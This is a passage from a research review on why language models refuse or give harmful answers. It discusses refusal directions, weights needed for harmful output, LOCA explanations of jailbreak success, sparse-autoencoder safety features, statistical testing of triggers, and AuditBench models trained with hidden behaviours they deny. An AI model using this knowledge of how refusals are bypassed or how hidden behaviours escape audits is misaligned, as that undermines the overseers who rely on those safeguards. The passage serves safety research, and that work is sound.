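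Zhang and colleagues also measured harm separately from refusal, and the two didn't change together. In Qwen3.5-4B, moving the hidden states along the direction changed refusal of harmless OR-Bench prompts by between +6 and −21.5 points. Over the same range, the average harmfulness of replies to a separate set of harmful requests stayed within 0.035 of its original value of 0.063, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test, rewording harmful prompts lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points across the eight models, but the share of harmful responses rose by at most 4 points. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, refusal fell by 16 points with no detectable rise in harm.

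Some of this gap is expected, because a reply that isn't a refusal can still be safe. Some edits also changed what the prompt asked for, so the model may have answered a less harmful request.

Researchers could use the same crossed design to look for triggers of harmful answers, with a harm judge's label as the outcome. The main difficulty is that harmful answers can be rare. In five of the eight models, about 1% or fewer of the original responses in the wording test were harmful, partly because the team had chosen prompts that the models usually refused. Assuming independent responses, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the effect, it takes about 30 responses to each version to detect a word that raises refusal from 10% to 40%, but about 2,300 to detect one that raises harmful answers from 1% to 2%.

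## Whether one internal mechanism accounts for unsafe answers

Rankings based on the refusal direction predict when a model refuses, but they don't explain harmful answers. A short explanation might be possible if many different input concepts lead to harmful answers through one shared process inside the model. If each kind of request has its own process, an accurate explanation would have to describe each process separately.

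A model gives an unsafe answer to a harmful request only if it attempts the task and the attempt contains harmful content. If refusals count as safe, then

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = P(\text{attempt} \mid x)\;P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{attempt}, x)$$

where an attempt is any response that tries to do what the user asked. Studies of refusal are about how often the model attempts the task. Studies of how models write harmful text are about how often the attempts are unsafe. The process could be shared at one stage and varied at the other.

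### Weights that several kinds of harm share

The best evidence for a shared process comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They looked for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that Llama 3.1 8B and two larger Qwen2.5 models need to write harmful answers.

The team first collected harmful answers from versions of each model that no longer refused. For each weight $W$, they calculated

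$$I = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

where $L$ is the negative log-probability of the harmful answer. Setting the weight to zero changes $L$ by about $-I$, so a strongly negative score means that the answer becomes less likely without that weight. The team set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except for those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in the 8B model) greatly reduced harmful answers. This result held across eight methods of bypassing refusals. Most general abilities remained, with the largest loss in following instructions.

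To see whether different harms share these weights, the team chose weights using one type of harm and tested the model on another, leaving out any example that fitted both. Weights chosen from answers about malware, for instance, also mattered for hate speech and physical harm, and almost every pair of types gave a similar result. The weights for different harms overlapped substantially but had almost no overlap with the weights for trivia questions.

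Two controls make the finding more convincing. Removing random weights of similar size, or the weights next in the ranking, didn't have the same effect. The team also couldn't remove factual knowledge in the same way without damaging other abilities, so the procedure doesn't find a separable set of weights for everything.

However, these weights are not the whole mechanism. Orgad and colleagues claim only that they are necessary, because a model without its other weights stops working. The edited models also refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice. The extra refusals can't explain the whole reduction in harm, since harmful answers still fell sharply when the team removed the models' ability to refuse. Those models often produced incoherent text instead of harmful answers.

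The weights may support answers to any request that resembles those a model has learned to refuse, whether or not the answers are harmful. That would explain the effect on financial advice. It would also fit the team's finding that the weights are easier to separate in models with safety training. In successive versions of Olmo 3 7B, removing the weights impaired harmful answers independently of refusal only after the model had trained on preferred and rejected responses. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, showed no such separation once the team removed refusal. The shared mechanism could therefore come partly from safety training, and models trained differently may not have it.

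The mechanism also doesn't account for every kind of unsafe answer. In emergent misalignment, training a model on bad advice in one narrow area, such as risky financial tips, makes it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Removing the weights for harmful answers didn't prevent this, although removing a different small set did. The main experiments used openly harmful requests, so they don't show whether insecure code or biased answers to ordinary requests depend on the weights for harmful answers.

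### Recognising harm and refusing

A model can also go wrong before it writes anything, either by failing to detect that a request is harmful or by detecting the harm and answering anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguishes these failures in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B by comparing hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token after it.

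At the end of the request, hidden states group mainly by whether the request is harmful. After the formatting tokens, they group mainly by whether the model will refuse. The paper derives a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2 the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request. To distinguish their effects, the paper follows each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model is to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction tends to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No". This is good evidence that only the harmfulness direction changes how the model assesses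 harm.

The paper also uses the hidden states at the end of the request to classify prompts that the models handled wrongly. The table gives the percentage classified correctly.

| Model | Harmless prompts that the model refused | Harmful prompts that the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6 | 54.6 |

Over-refusal mostly seems to occur even though the model represents the request as harmless. The evidence about harmful answers is more mixed. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, 41% to 45% of the harmful requests that the model answered looked harmless in its hidden states. Some of these may be classification errors or requests whose harmfulness is debatable. But if many are neither, a concept could lead these models to a harmful answer in at least two ways, by hiding the harm or by weakening refusal.

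Orgad and colleagues' results fit this separation. After they removed the weights for harmful answers, the models could still largely refuse harmful requests, detect them and explain why they are harmful. The team sometimes had to supply the start of a reply to stop the models from refusing the detection and explanation tasks. Removing refusal left the ability to write harmful answers intact. Further training on harmful examples restored most harmful answers, so removing the weights had not erased the underlying knowledge.

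### The case for explaining one prompt at a time

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) doubt that one explanation can cover all jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They argue that different jailbreaks may act on different internal concepts, and that the same jailbreak strategy may work for one kind of harmful request but not another. Their method, LOCA, therefore explains one successful jailbreak at a time.

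LOCA starts with a harmful request that the model refused and a rewritten version that it answered. It looks for the smallest set of changes to the hidden states of the answered version that brings the refusal back. Each change affects one token along one direction $v$, which comes from a sparse autoencoder and usually has a readable label. LOCA predicts the effect of each possible change as

$$d(i, v) = \bigl(\nabla_{h_i}\mathrm{KL} \cdot v\bigr)\,\bigl((h'_i - h_i)\cdot v\bigr)$$

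Here $h_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$ in the answered version, and $h'_i$ is the state of a matching token in the refused version. KL measures how much the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply differ between the two versions. LOCA makes the change with the most negative $d$, recalculates all the predictions, and repeats.

LOCA restored refusal in Llama 3.1 8B after an average of six to eight changes in early layers. In the layers where it worked, it needed an average of about nine changes for Gemma 3 27B, ten for Qwen3 8B and twelve for Gemma 2 2B. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted to this task, often failed even after 20 changes. These methods average the model's sensitivity over all tokens and choose every change in advance. LOCA did worse when Kumar and Ahuja gave it the same limitations.

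This comparison shows the drawbacks of averaging over tokens and ignoring interactions. It doesn't show that jailbreaks lack a common mechanism, because it only tested explanations of single prompts, not global ones.

The measure of success is also narrow. LOCA counts refusal as restored when the reply's first token matches that of the original refusal. In 10% of the Llama pairs, the refused and answered versions already began with the same word, so the measure can't distinguish them. Kumar and Ahuja also judged full replies for 50 Llama cases, and LOCA still did better than the other methods.

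### Varied triggers with a shared output stage

These findings don't necessarily conflict, because LOCA explains why a model attempted a task, while Orgad and colleagues' edit mainly affects what the model can write once it makes an attempt. Suppose a model attempts 2% of harmful requests, and 80% of its attempts are unsafe. One change of wording raises the attempt rate to 30% for requests about fraud only, and another does the same for requests about violence only. Each change raises the rate of unsafe answers on its topic from 1.6% to 24%.

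Now suppose that removing a shared set of weights lowers the unsafe share of attempts from 80% to 10%. The rates of unsafe answers then fall to 0.2% without the changes in wording and 3% with them. This one edit works for both topics, but a list of triggers must still include both wordings and the topic on which each one works. A shared output stage can therefore make harmful answers easier to prevent without making the triggers easier to list.

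Some of LOCA's results suggest that different triggers converge before the model replies. In early layers of Llama, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's request. In middle layers, it shifted towards punctuation and the formatting tokens after the request, where *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds the refusal signal. LOCA also worked about as well when it matched tokens in the two versions at random. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in the refused version may carry the same safety information. If so, part of each local explanation is not specific to its prompt.

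The harmfulness directions in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* vary more between risk categories than the refusal directions do. Most plausibly, the tested models recognise harm in several ways, but refusal and the writing of harmful text each have a large shared component. Nobody has yet followed the same prompts through all these stages. Researchers could do so by applying LOCA to many successful prompts and counting how often the same features appear in each layer. Frequent repetition would support a short global explanation of why refusals fail.

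### How internal features get their names

Such a count would be possible to interpret only if the features had reliable names. Sparse autoencoders, which also help researchers find candidate concepts in prompts, can break a model's activations into thousands of features. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used them to catalogue 2,059 safety features in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, covering pornography, politics, violence and terror.

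To find these features, the team had a language model rewrite texts to remove one concept while changing as little else as possible. Features that were active mainly on the original texts became candidates. A reasoning model then labelled each feature from example texts, much as in HypotheSAEs. To score each label, another model used it to predict the feature's activations, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

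The average score was 0.33 when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the labels, 0.29 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did and 0.19 when QwQ-32B did. Even a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activation. Weng and colleagues consider a feature interpretable by people if it scores above 0.2, but a feature can pass that threshold and still often be active where its label doesn't apply, or inactive where it does.

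The number of safety features found also depends on the autoencoder. For one layer of the same model, the team found 366 labelled safety features when the autoencoder could use 20 features at a time, 1,160 with 200, 264 with 1,000, and none with 2,000. The model was the same each time, so the number of features found doesn't show how many safety concepts the model has.

A catalogue can miss a concept that the model uses. Weng and colleagues asked the model about 20 adult websites and tracked three features associated with such sites. The features were barely active for OnlyFans, even though the model confidently classified it as an adult site. The researchers suggest that the model either used other features or associated the site only weakly with explicit content. Someone who relied on those three features would wrongly conclude that the model didn't recognise the site.

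### When a feature's label fails

A feature's label is a global explanation, because it summarises in one phrase how the feature behaves across many texts. It can fail in the same ways as an average score. For example, it may describe the feature's most common use and omit a rare one that matters for safety.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched for features that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B need in order to refuse. They found 2,538 in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Some had labels about harm or violence, but most had labels about programming or punctuation. The team suggests that the features may represent general grammar, or that the texts used to write the labels were unsuitable. In the second case, the features could be important for refusal despite their misleading labels.

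These numbers also show that the answer to "one mechanism or many" depends on what is counted. Arditi and colleagues could change refusal with a single direction, but one direction can be the sum of many sparse features. The difference between Gemma and Llama is hard to interpret because the team searched much larger sets of features in Gemma.

The search marked 77 features in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma as necessary on prompts where they were inactive. They mattered because some of them became active when the team suppressed other features, which helped preserve the refusal. As with "kill" and "murder" in one prompt, testing one feature at a time won't reveal these backups, and a list of active features leaves them out.

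The team also assigned Llama's features to harm categories based on which prompts activated them. Three people then chose categories after reading each feature's description and the texts that activated it most strongly. The two sets of labels agreed only 13.4% of the time. This is a strict test, since people could choose several categories or none, and the automatic method counted any activation above zero. Still, the low agreement shows that a feature can be active on prompts about a kind of harm without representing that harm.

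The features also depend on the particular autoencoder. Prakash and colleagues note that Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of features overlapped between training runs.

LOCA's explanations have the same weakness. In one case, the last change before refusal returned was an increase in a feature whose label described generally harmless questions. That makes no sense as a reason to refuse, and Kumar and Ahuja conclude that they probably misread the feature. The experiment still shows that the change helped restore refusal.

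### Following concepts while the model writes

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, track concepts in the response instead of the prompt. Their method assigns the hidden state of each generated token to the most similar of 800 learned patterns, which they call concepts. It then estimates how harmful each concept is from the training responses that contain it:

$$p_c = \frac{H_c + 10r}{N_c + 10}$$

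Here $N_c$ is the number of responses that contain concept $c$, $H_c$ is the number of those that are harmful, and $r$ is the harmful share of all responses. If a concept appears in 20 responses, 15 of them harmful, and 30% of all responses are harmful, then $p_c$ is (15 + 3) / 30 = 60%. The formula pulls estimates for rare concepts towards the overall rate, and it measures only association.

TRACE uses the concepts to detect harmful responses as a model writes them. It can also move a hidden state from a concept associated with harm towards a similar benign one. In Qwen3 8B, this lowered the share of successful attacks from 87% to 31% on prompts that had originally produced harmful responses. Refusals rose only from 24.8% to 25.4% on prompts that had originally produced safe responses. Adding a refusal direction instead eliminated successful attacks but raised refusals on the latter prompts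 to 96.5%.

TRACE therefore reduced harmful answers without making the model refuse much more, which fits the idea that refusing and writing harmful text are partly separate. The effect was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, where the share of harmful answers fell from 85% to 59% on the same benchmark. Garg and colleagues warn that part of the reduction may come from the edited text being worse. The edited responses failed one of their quality checks in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark.

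TRACE records the concepts, but much of the record has no readable meaning. Another language model tried three times to name each of the 796 concepts that were common enough to test. At least two of the three attempts agreed for 422 concepts (53%), which covered 46.4% of the tokens in the test responses.

The named concepts account for only part of what TRACE detects. In the harmful responses it caught, concepts labelled as harmful made up about 6% of the record up to the point of detection, compared with 0.2% in safe responses, so most of the record consists of other concepts. TRACE edited 283 harmful Qwen responses, and only 79 of them contained an edit from a concept labelled harmful to one labelled benign. In the other 204, the labels don't make clear what changed.

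TRACE alone doesn't identify what in the prompt started a sequence of concepts, so researchers could combine it with matched edits, changing one concept in each prompt and comparing the concepts that follow in the responses. If different edits led to the same sequence, this would be evidence that their effects converge.

### Models with concepts built in

Sparse autoencoders and TRACE describe a model after training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead built concepts into a language model, Steerling-8B. They labelled its training text using a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained the model to pass information through a concept layer just before it outputs each token.

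This layer splits a token's score into parts that add up exactly. In simplified form,

$$\ell_y = \ell_y^{\text{known}} + \ell_y^{\text{unknown}} + \ell_y^{\text{residual}}$$

where $\ell_y$ is the score of token $y$. The known part comes from concepts in the library, the unknown part from learned concepts without labels, and the residual from information that didn't pass through either. The model remains fairly capable. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

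The contributions to a model's preference can add up exactly and still leave most of it unexplained. Suppose that a token that begins a refusal scores 2.0 points higher than one that begins an answer, and that known concepts contribute 0.4 of the difference, unknown concepts 1.1 and the residual 0.5. The known concepts then explain only a fifth of the model's preference for refusing. The residual alone understates what is missing, because the unknown concepts have no readable meaning either.

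Autoencoders leave a residual too, since they don't reproduce a model's activations perfectly. Weng and colleagues measured how much the model's error in predicting the next token rose when they replaced the activations with the reconstruction. With 200 features at a time, the error rose by 0.07 at one place in a layer and by 1.09 at another, where the features missed a lot of information that the model needed.

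Madsen and colleagues report that larger training budgets increase the share of predictions that passes through concepts. This is encouraging, but an average over ordinary text can hide a large residual in rare harmful responses. Researchers should therefore report the unknown part and the residual separately for refusals, over-refusals and unsafe answers.

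## Testing a global explanation before relying on it

A word ranking, a rule list or a labelled internal feature usually fits the prompts that researchers used to build it. To find out whether it also holds for other prompts, they can run these tests in order:

1. Freeze the explanation. Before collecting new responses, researchers write down the concepts, the population of prompts, the outcome, the judge and the size of the effects they expect. If two people read this text and predict different outcomes for the same prompt, the explanation is too vague to test.
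2. Predict the outcomes of new prompts from the same population. If the predictions are poor, the explanation probably fits accidents of the original prompts.
3. Compare the predictions with simpler ones, such as always giving the most common outcome, using only the harm category, or asking a language model which words sound dangerous. If the explanation does no better, it may be true but adds nothing.
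4. Edit the named concepts in matched prompts. If the outcome doesn't change, either the concept only predicts the outcome or the edit left its meaning in place.
5. Repeat the edits with new wordings and with prompts from another source. An effect that disappears with new wordings belongs to a phrase, not to the concept. If it disappears with another source, the claim needs a narrower population.
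6. Repeat the tests on the next version of the model. A failure here doesn't refute the claim about the old version, but developers can't use the claim for the model they now run.

An explanation can fail the second test and pass the fourth. Suppose a word raises the refusal rate from 2% to 30% but occurs in one prompt in 1,000. It accounts for about 1% of all refusals, so it barely helps predict them despite its large effect.

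In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated much of this sequence for single prompts. Their agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it. The question stays fixed while the agent edits the prompt and a classifier labels 30 new responses to each version. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

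The team also had an agent redo each edit from a short description of it. For Gemma, 204 of 1,637 results didn't recur, even though the team had already removed cases with vague causes. About one in eight results therefore depended on the exact wording of the edit or on chance, so the fifth test is worth running.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a word raises the rate of unsafe responses from 5% to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of prompts needed in each group is

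$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.1375}{0.05^2} \approx 430$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. The test therefore takes about 430 independent prompts with the word and 430 without it. Matched edits can need fewer. If the correlation between the outcomes of a prompt's two versions is 0.3, about 310 pairs are enough.

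These numbers are for one concept. If researchers test 500 concepts that have no effect, about 25 will look like triggers at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0001. This raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.89 and the required sample size to about 1,230 prompts per group.

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false trigger, which is stricter than necessary for a list of candidates. False-discovery control limits the average share of false triggers in the list. The usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $k$ with a limit of $qk/m$, where $q$ is the acceptable share. It finds the largest p-value below its limit and accepts that concept and every concept with a smaller p-value. With 500 concepts and $q$ = 10%, the limit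 is 0.0002 at rank 1 and 0.0014 at rank 7.

The table gives the expected results if 20 of the 500 concepts raise the rate from 5% to 10% and the other 480 have no effect on it.

| Method | Real / false triggers, 430 prompts per group | Real / false triggers, 1,230 prompts per group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16 / 24 | 20 / 24 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | 7 / 0.8 | 19 / 2 |
| Bonferroni | 3 / 0.05 | 16 / 0.05 |

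Using more prompts doesn't reduce the number of false triggers in the first row, because the significance level sets that number. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the correction to all comparisons so that users can't correct only for the ones they report.

Researchers could use fewer responses by testing in two stages. They would first screen all 500 concepts with 430 prompts per group and no correction, then retest the 40 or so that pass on about 910 new prompts per group, with a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests. This takes about 41% as many responses as testing all 500 with 1,230 prompts per group, but it would find about 13 of the 20 real triggers instead of 16, because each has to pass twice.

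#### Why repeated responses are not extra prompts

If researchers reach 430 responses by collecting ten for each of 43 prompts, they need to adjust for the repetition. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard adjustment, the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho\,(k-1)$$

Here $k$ is the number of responses per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the 430 responses carry about as much information as 78 independent ones. At that correlation, even unlimited responses to the 43 prompts would carry no more information than 86 independent ones.

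Different prompts can also be too similar to count as independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error for a reading test in which many questions share a passage. It was 1.34 points when he accounted for the shared passages and 0.44 when he ignored them. Prompts from one template cause the same problem, so Karvonen and colleagues kept at most five prompts with the same first 100 characters.

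The usual solution is to calculate clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related responses as a unit. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups for this method, because with fewer groups, the standard errors tend to be too small. For small sets of grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

This adjustment can change which concepts count as triggers. *Framing the Narrative* put up to 2,700 user biographies before each of 116 survey questions, so every question and every biography appeared many times. After clustering by question and biography, the large effects of a user's ideology remained, but several of the small effects of race and age were no longer significant.

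### Controls with random concepts

A correction for multiple tests works only if the p-values are right. Another safeguard is to run the whole method on data with nothing to find.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. In a standard analysis that did not correct for multiple tests, some of the salmon's brain regions seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper describes a similar test on a language model with random weights. A simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews from the model's hidden states better than chance, even though the model had learned nothing. A result well above chance can therefore be weak evidence of what a model learned in training.

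TCAV, a method for image classifiers from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), made random concepts a standard control. To test whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the network's hidden states for striped pictures from those for random pictures, which gives a direction for stripes. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which moving the hidden state slightly in this direction raises the network's zebra output.

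Any two sets of pictures produce some direction, so a high score could occur by chance. TCAV therefore repeats the procedure with many sets of random pictures and also calculates scores for "concepts" made only of random pictures. A t-test compares the two groups of scores, and researchers discard the concept if the scores don't differ significantly.

Later work found weaknesses in this control. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction can depend strongly on the fairly arbitrary choice of non-concept examples. *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that the score counts each picture as 0 or 1, so it can vary a lot between runs.

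#### Random directions in language models

Recent studies of language models mostly use random directions as controls. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the direction under study with a random one of the same size and found no clear change in how often the model declined to answer, though it ran this control only once. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) added vectors to models' hidden states and asked the models to locate them. With random vectors, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 0.84% of trials, Llama-3.1-8B in 6.71% and Gemma-3-12B in none, over 180,000 trials each. These rates were far below those for vectors that represent concepts.

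Beating a random direction is an easy test to pass, however. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random direction has an expected squared overlap of $1/d$ with any particular direction, or about 0.02% when $d$ is 4,096. A random direction will therefore have almost no effect on most things a researcher measures, as *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) acknowledges about its own control.

The number of controls also limits how small the p-value can be. *Geometric Evolution Maps* compares each concept with ten random directions, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 controls, and a Bonferroni correction for 500 concepts would require about 10,000.

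A stricter control than a random direction is a direction built from the same data with the labels shuffled, because it still reflects the topics and style of the prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) runs both controls and finds that their results differ more in spread than in average, so a direction that stands out clearly against one may not stand out against the other.

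Researchers can test concepts in prompts the same way, by shuffling the outcomes among prompts from the same source and rerunning the whole search. If the real data produce 30 triggers and the shuffled data produce 25 on average, most of the 30 are probably false. For matched edits, the equivalent control is to insert or replace random words with similar length, frequency and grammar. Shuffling shows only whether chance could explain the result, so the concepts that pass still need to be tested with matched edits.

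### Whether a reader can predict the model

An explanation can include real triggers and still leave readers unable to predict what the model will do. Counterfactual simulatability measures how well a reader of an explanation can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model whose explanation for why dolphins swim is that all aquatic animals do. A reader would expect the model to output that starfish swim too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

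Readers can often guess a model's behaviour without help, so the test needs a comparison without the explanation, which GloVE's user study lacked. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the difference as a share of the possible improvement:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors, so its normalised gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%.

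The team turned seven public datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Eighteen models answered the questions and explained their answers. Five predictor models then guessed how each model would answer a similar question that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%.

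Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the team swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, although the numbers were still equal. Researchers should therefore report how many predictions an explanation turned from right to wrong, as well as the net gain.

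These results are about a model's explanation of a single answer, and none of the questions measured refusals or harmful answers. Researchers could test a list of triggers in the same way by asking readers to predict, with and without the list, whether the model will refuse new prompts. The prompts should include many pairs that differ in outcome, so that a reader can't do well by always making the same prediction.

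#### A test of tools that read hidden states

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on three tools, including sparse autoencoders, that describe a model's hidden states. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, could also consult one of the tools, and estimated whether the edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They scored its estimates by AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

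None of the tools helped on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, changing the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings. Their outputs often described both the concept and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool describes hidden states in sentences, but of the claims in which the concept did cause the behaviour, its descriptions included that causal link for only 0.6%.

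This is fairly strong evidence against using these descriptions to explain why a model behaved as it did. But the team selected behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of responses and had causes that an edit could reveal. The results provide little evidence about rare harmful answers or about tools that change the hidden states instead of reading them.

### Models with planted behaviours

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's triggers, so researchers can't check how many an explanation has missed. They can check this with models they have trained to behave in a particular way. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to admit to it.

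Some of the behaviours have triggers in the input. One model praises the work of users who say they are researchers at Anthropic but treats other users normally. Another withholds information when a user might harm animals, a condition similar to a refusal trigger.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many pieces of text for the target model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed hidden states helped with some models but did worse overall than the best text-only tools.

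Success also depended on the trigger. The agent found the concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs with ordinary conversation. It rarely found the special treatment of Anthropic researchers until it had a tool that made the model write users' messages. With that tool, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

The scoring is lenient if the goal is a list of triggers. One right guess in ten counts as a success, so an agent could get a perfect score with 90% of its guesses wrong. A benchmark for global explanations should also count how many guesses are wrong.

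#### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

The way researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour, which were the easiest to audit. It was 22.2% for the hardest models, which had learned from conversations demonstrating the behaviour and then received stronger training against confessing.

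These models might also have differed in how often they showed the behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models and adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often. A tool that answers questions about hidden states identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% in models that learned it by imitating another model's responses. The ranking of training methods also changed between behaviours and between base models, so a good result on one planted model is weak evidence that a tool will work on another.

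Planted behaviours can leave clues that natural ones lack. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that asking a model whether it has any surprising beliefs often reveals a planted fact, because of quirks in the training documents. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a similar reason why their three tools succeeded on planted behaviours but failed on natural ones: narrow training can make a planted concept show up in hidden states even when the prompt is unrelated to it, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt.

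*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes stricter standards for models with planted behaviours. Such a model should show the behaviour reliably, keep its general abilities, and have responses and hidden states that look normal on other prompts. Meeting these standards would remove some of the clues to the planted behaviour, but the triggers would still be ones that researchers thought of, as in RuleSHAP's benchmark.

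For now, planted behaviours are more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. A method that misses an obvious planted trigger will probably miss subtler natural ones, but finding planted triggers is weak evidence that it will find natural ones. Unusual hidden states are less of a problem for methods that only edit prompts and count outcomes, but those methods still need tests on triggers that are rare, gradual or dependent on context.

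### A report for an invented trigger

The following report is for an invented model at a help desk for programmers. The results are also invented, but the intervals are calculated from the counts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In questions about software processes, "kill" instead of "stop" raises refusal by 6 percentage points (95% interval 3.8 to 8.2) |
| Model | Desk-8B, version 2.1, with the help desk's system prompt, temperature 0.7 and no separate safety classifier |
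| Prompts | 600 harmless English questions from different users, August 2026; none used in the search for triggers |
| Edit | Replace "stop" with "kill" and change nothing else; one response per version |
| Outcome and judge | Full refusal; two people label each response without seeing the prompt, and a third settles disagreements |
| Frozen prediction | A rise of at least 3 points, written down before the test |
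| Concepts tested | Five words, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.01; p < 0.0001 for "kill" |
| Counts | 48 refusals with "kill" and 12 with "stop"; 42 prompts refused only with "kill", 6 only with "stop" and 6 with both |
| Control edit | "Halt" instead of "stop": +0.3 points (−0.9 to +1.6) |
| Simple baseline | A language model that saw only the five words also chose "kill" as the likeliest trigger, so the test adds the size of the effect, not the word |
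| New wording | "Killing" instead of "stopping", 300 prompts: +5.0 points (2.1 to 7.9) |
| New source | 450 questions from a public programming forum: +4.0 points (1.8 to 6.2) |
| Next version | Version 2.2, same 600 prompts: +0.5 points (−0.8 to +1.8); the claim applies only to version 2.1 |
| Unsafe responses | None, but every request was harmless |
| Not covered | Harmful requests; other uses of "kill", such as in games or gardening; other languages; longer conversations; other system prompts; the internal cause; whether the rise is small on every prompt or large on a few |
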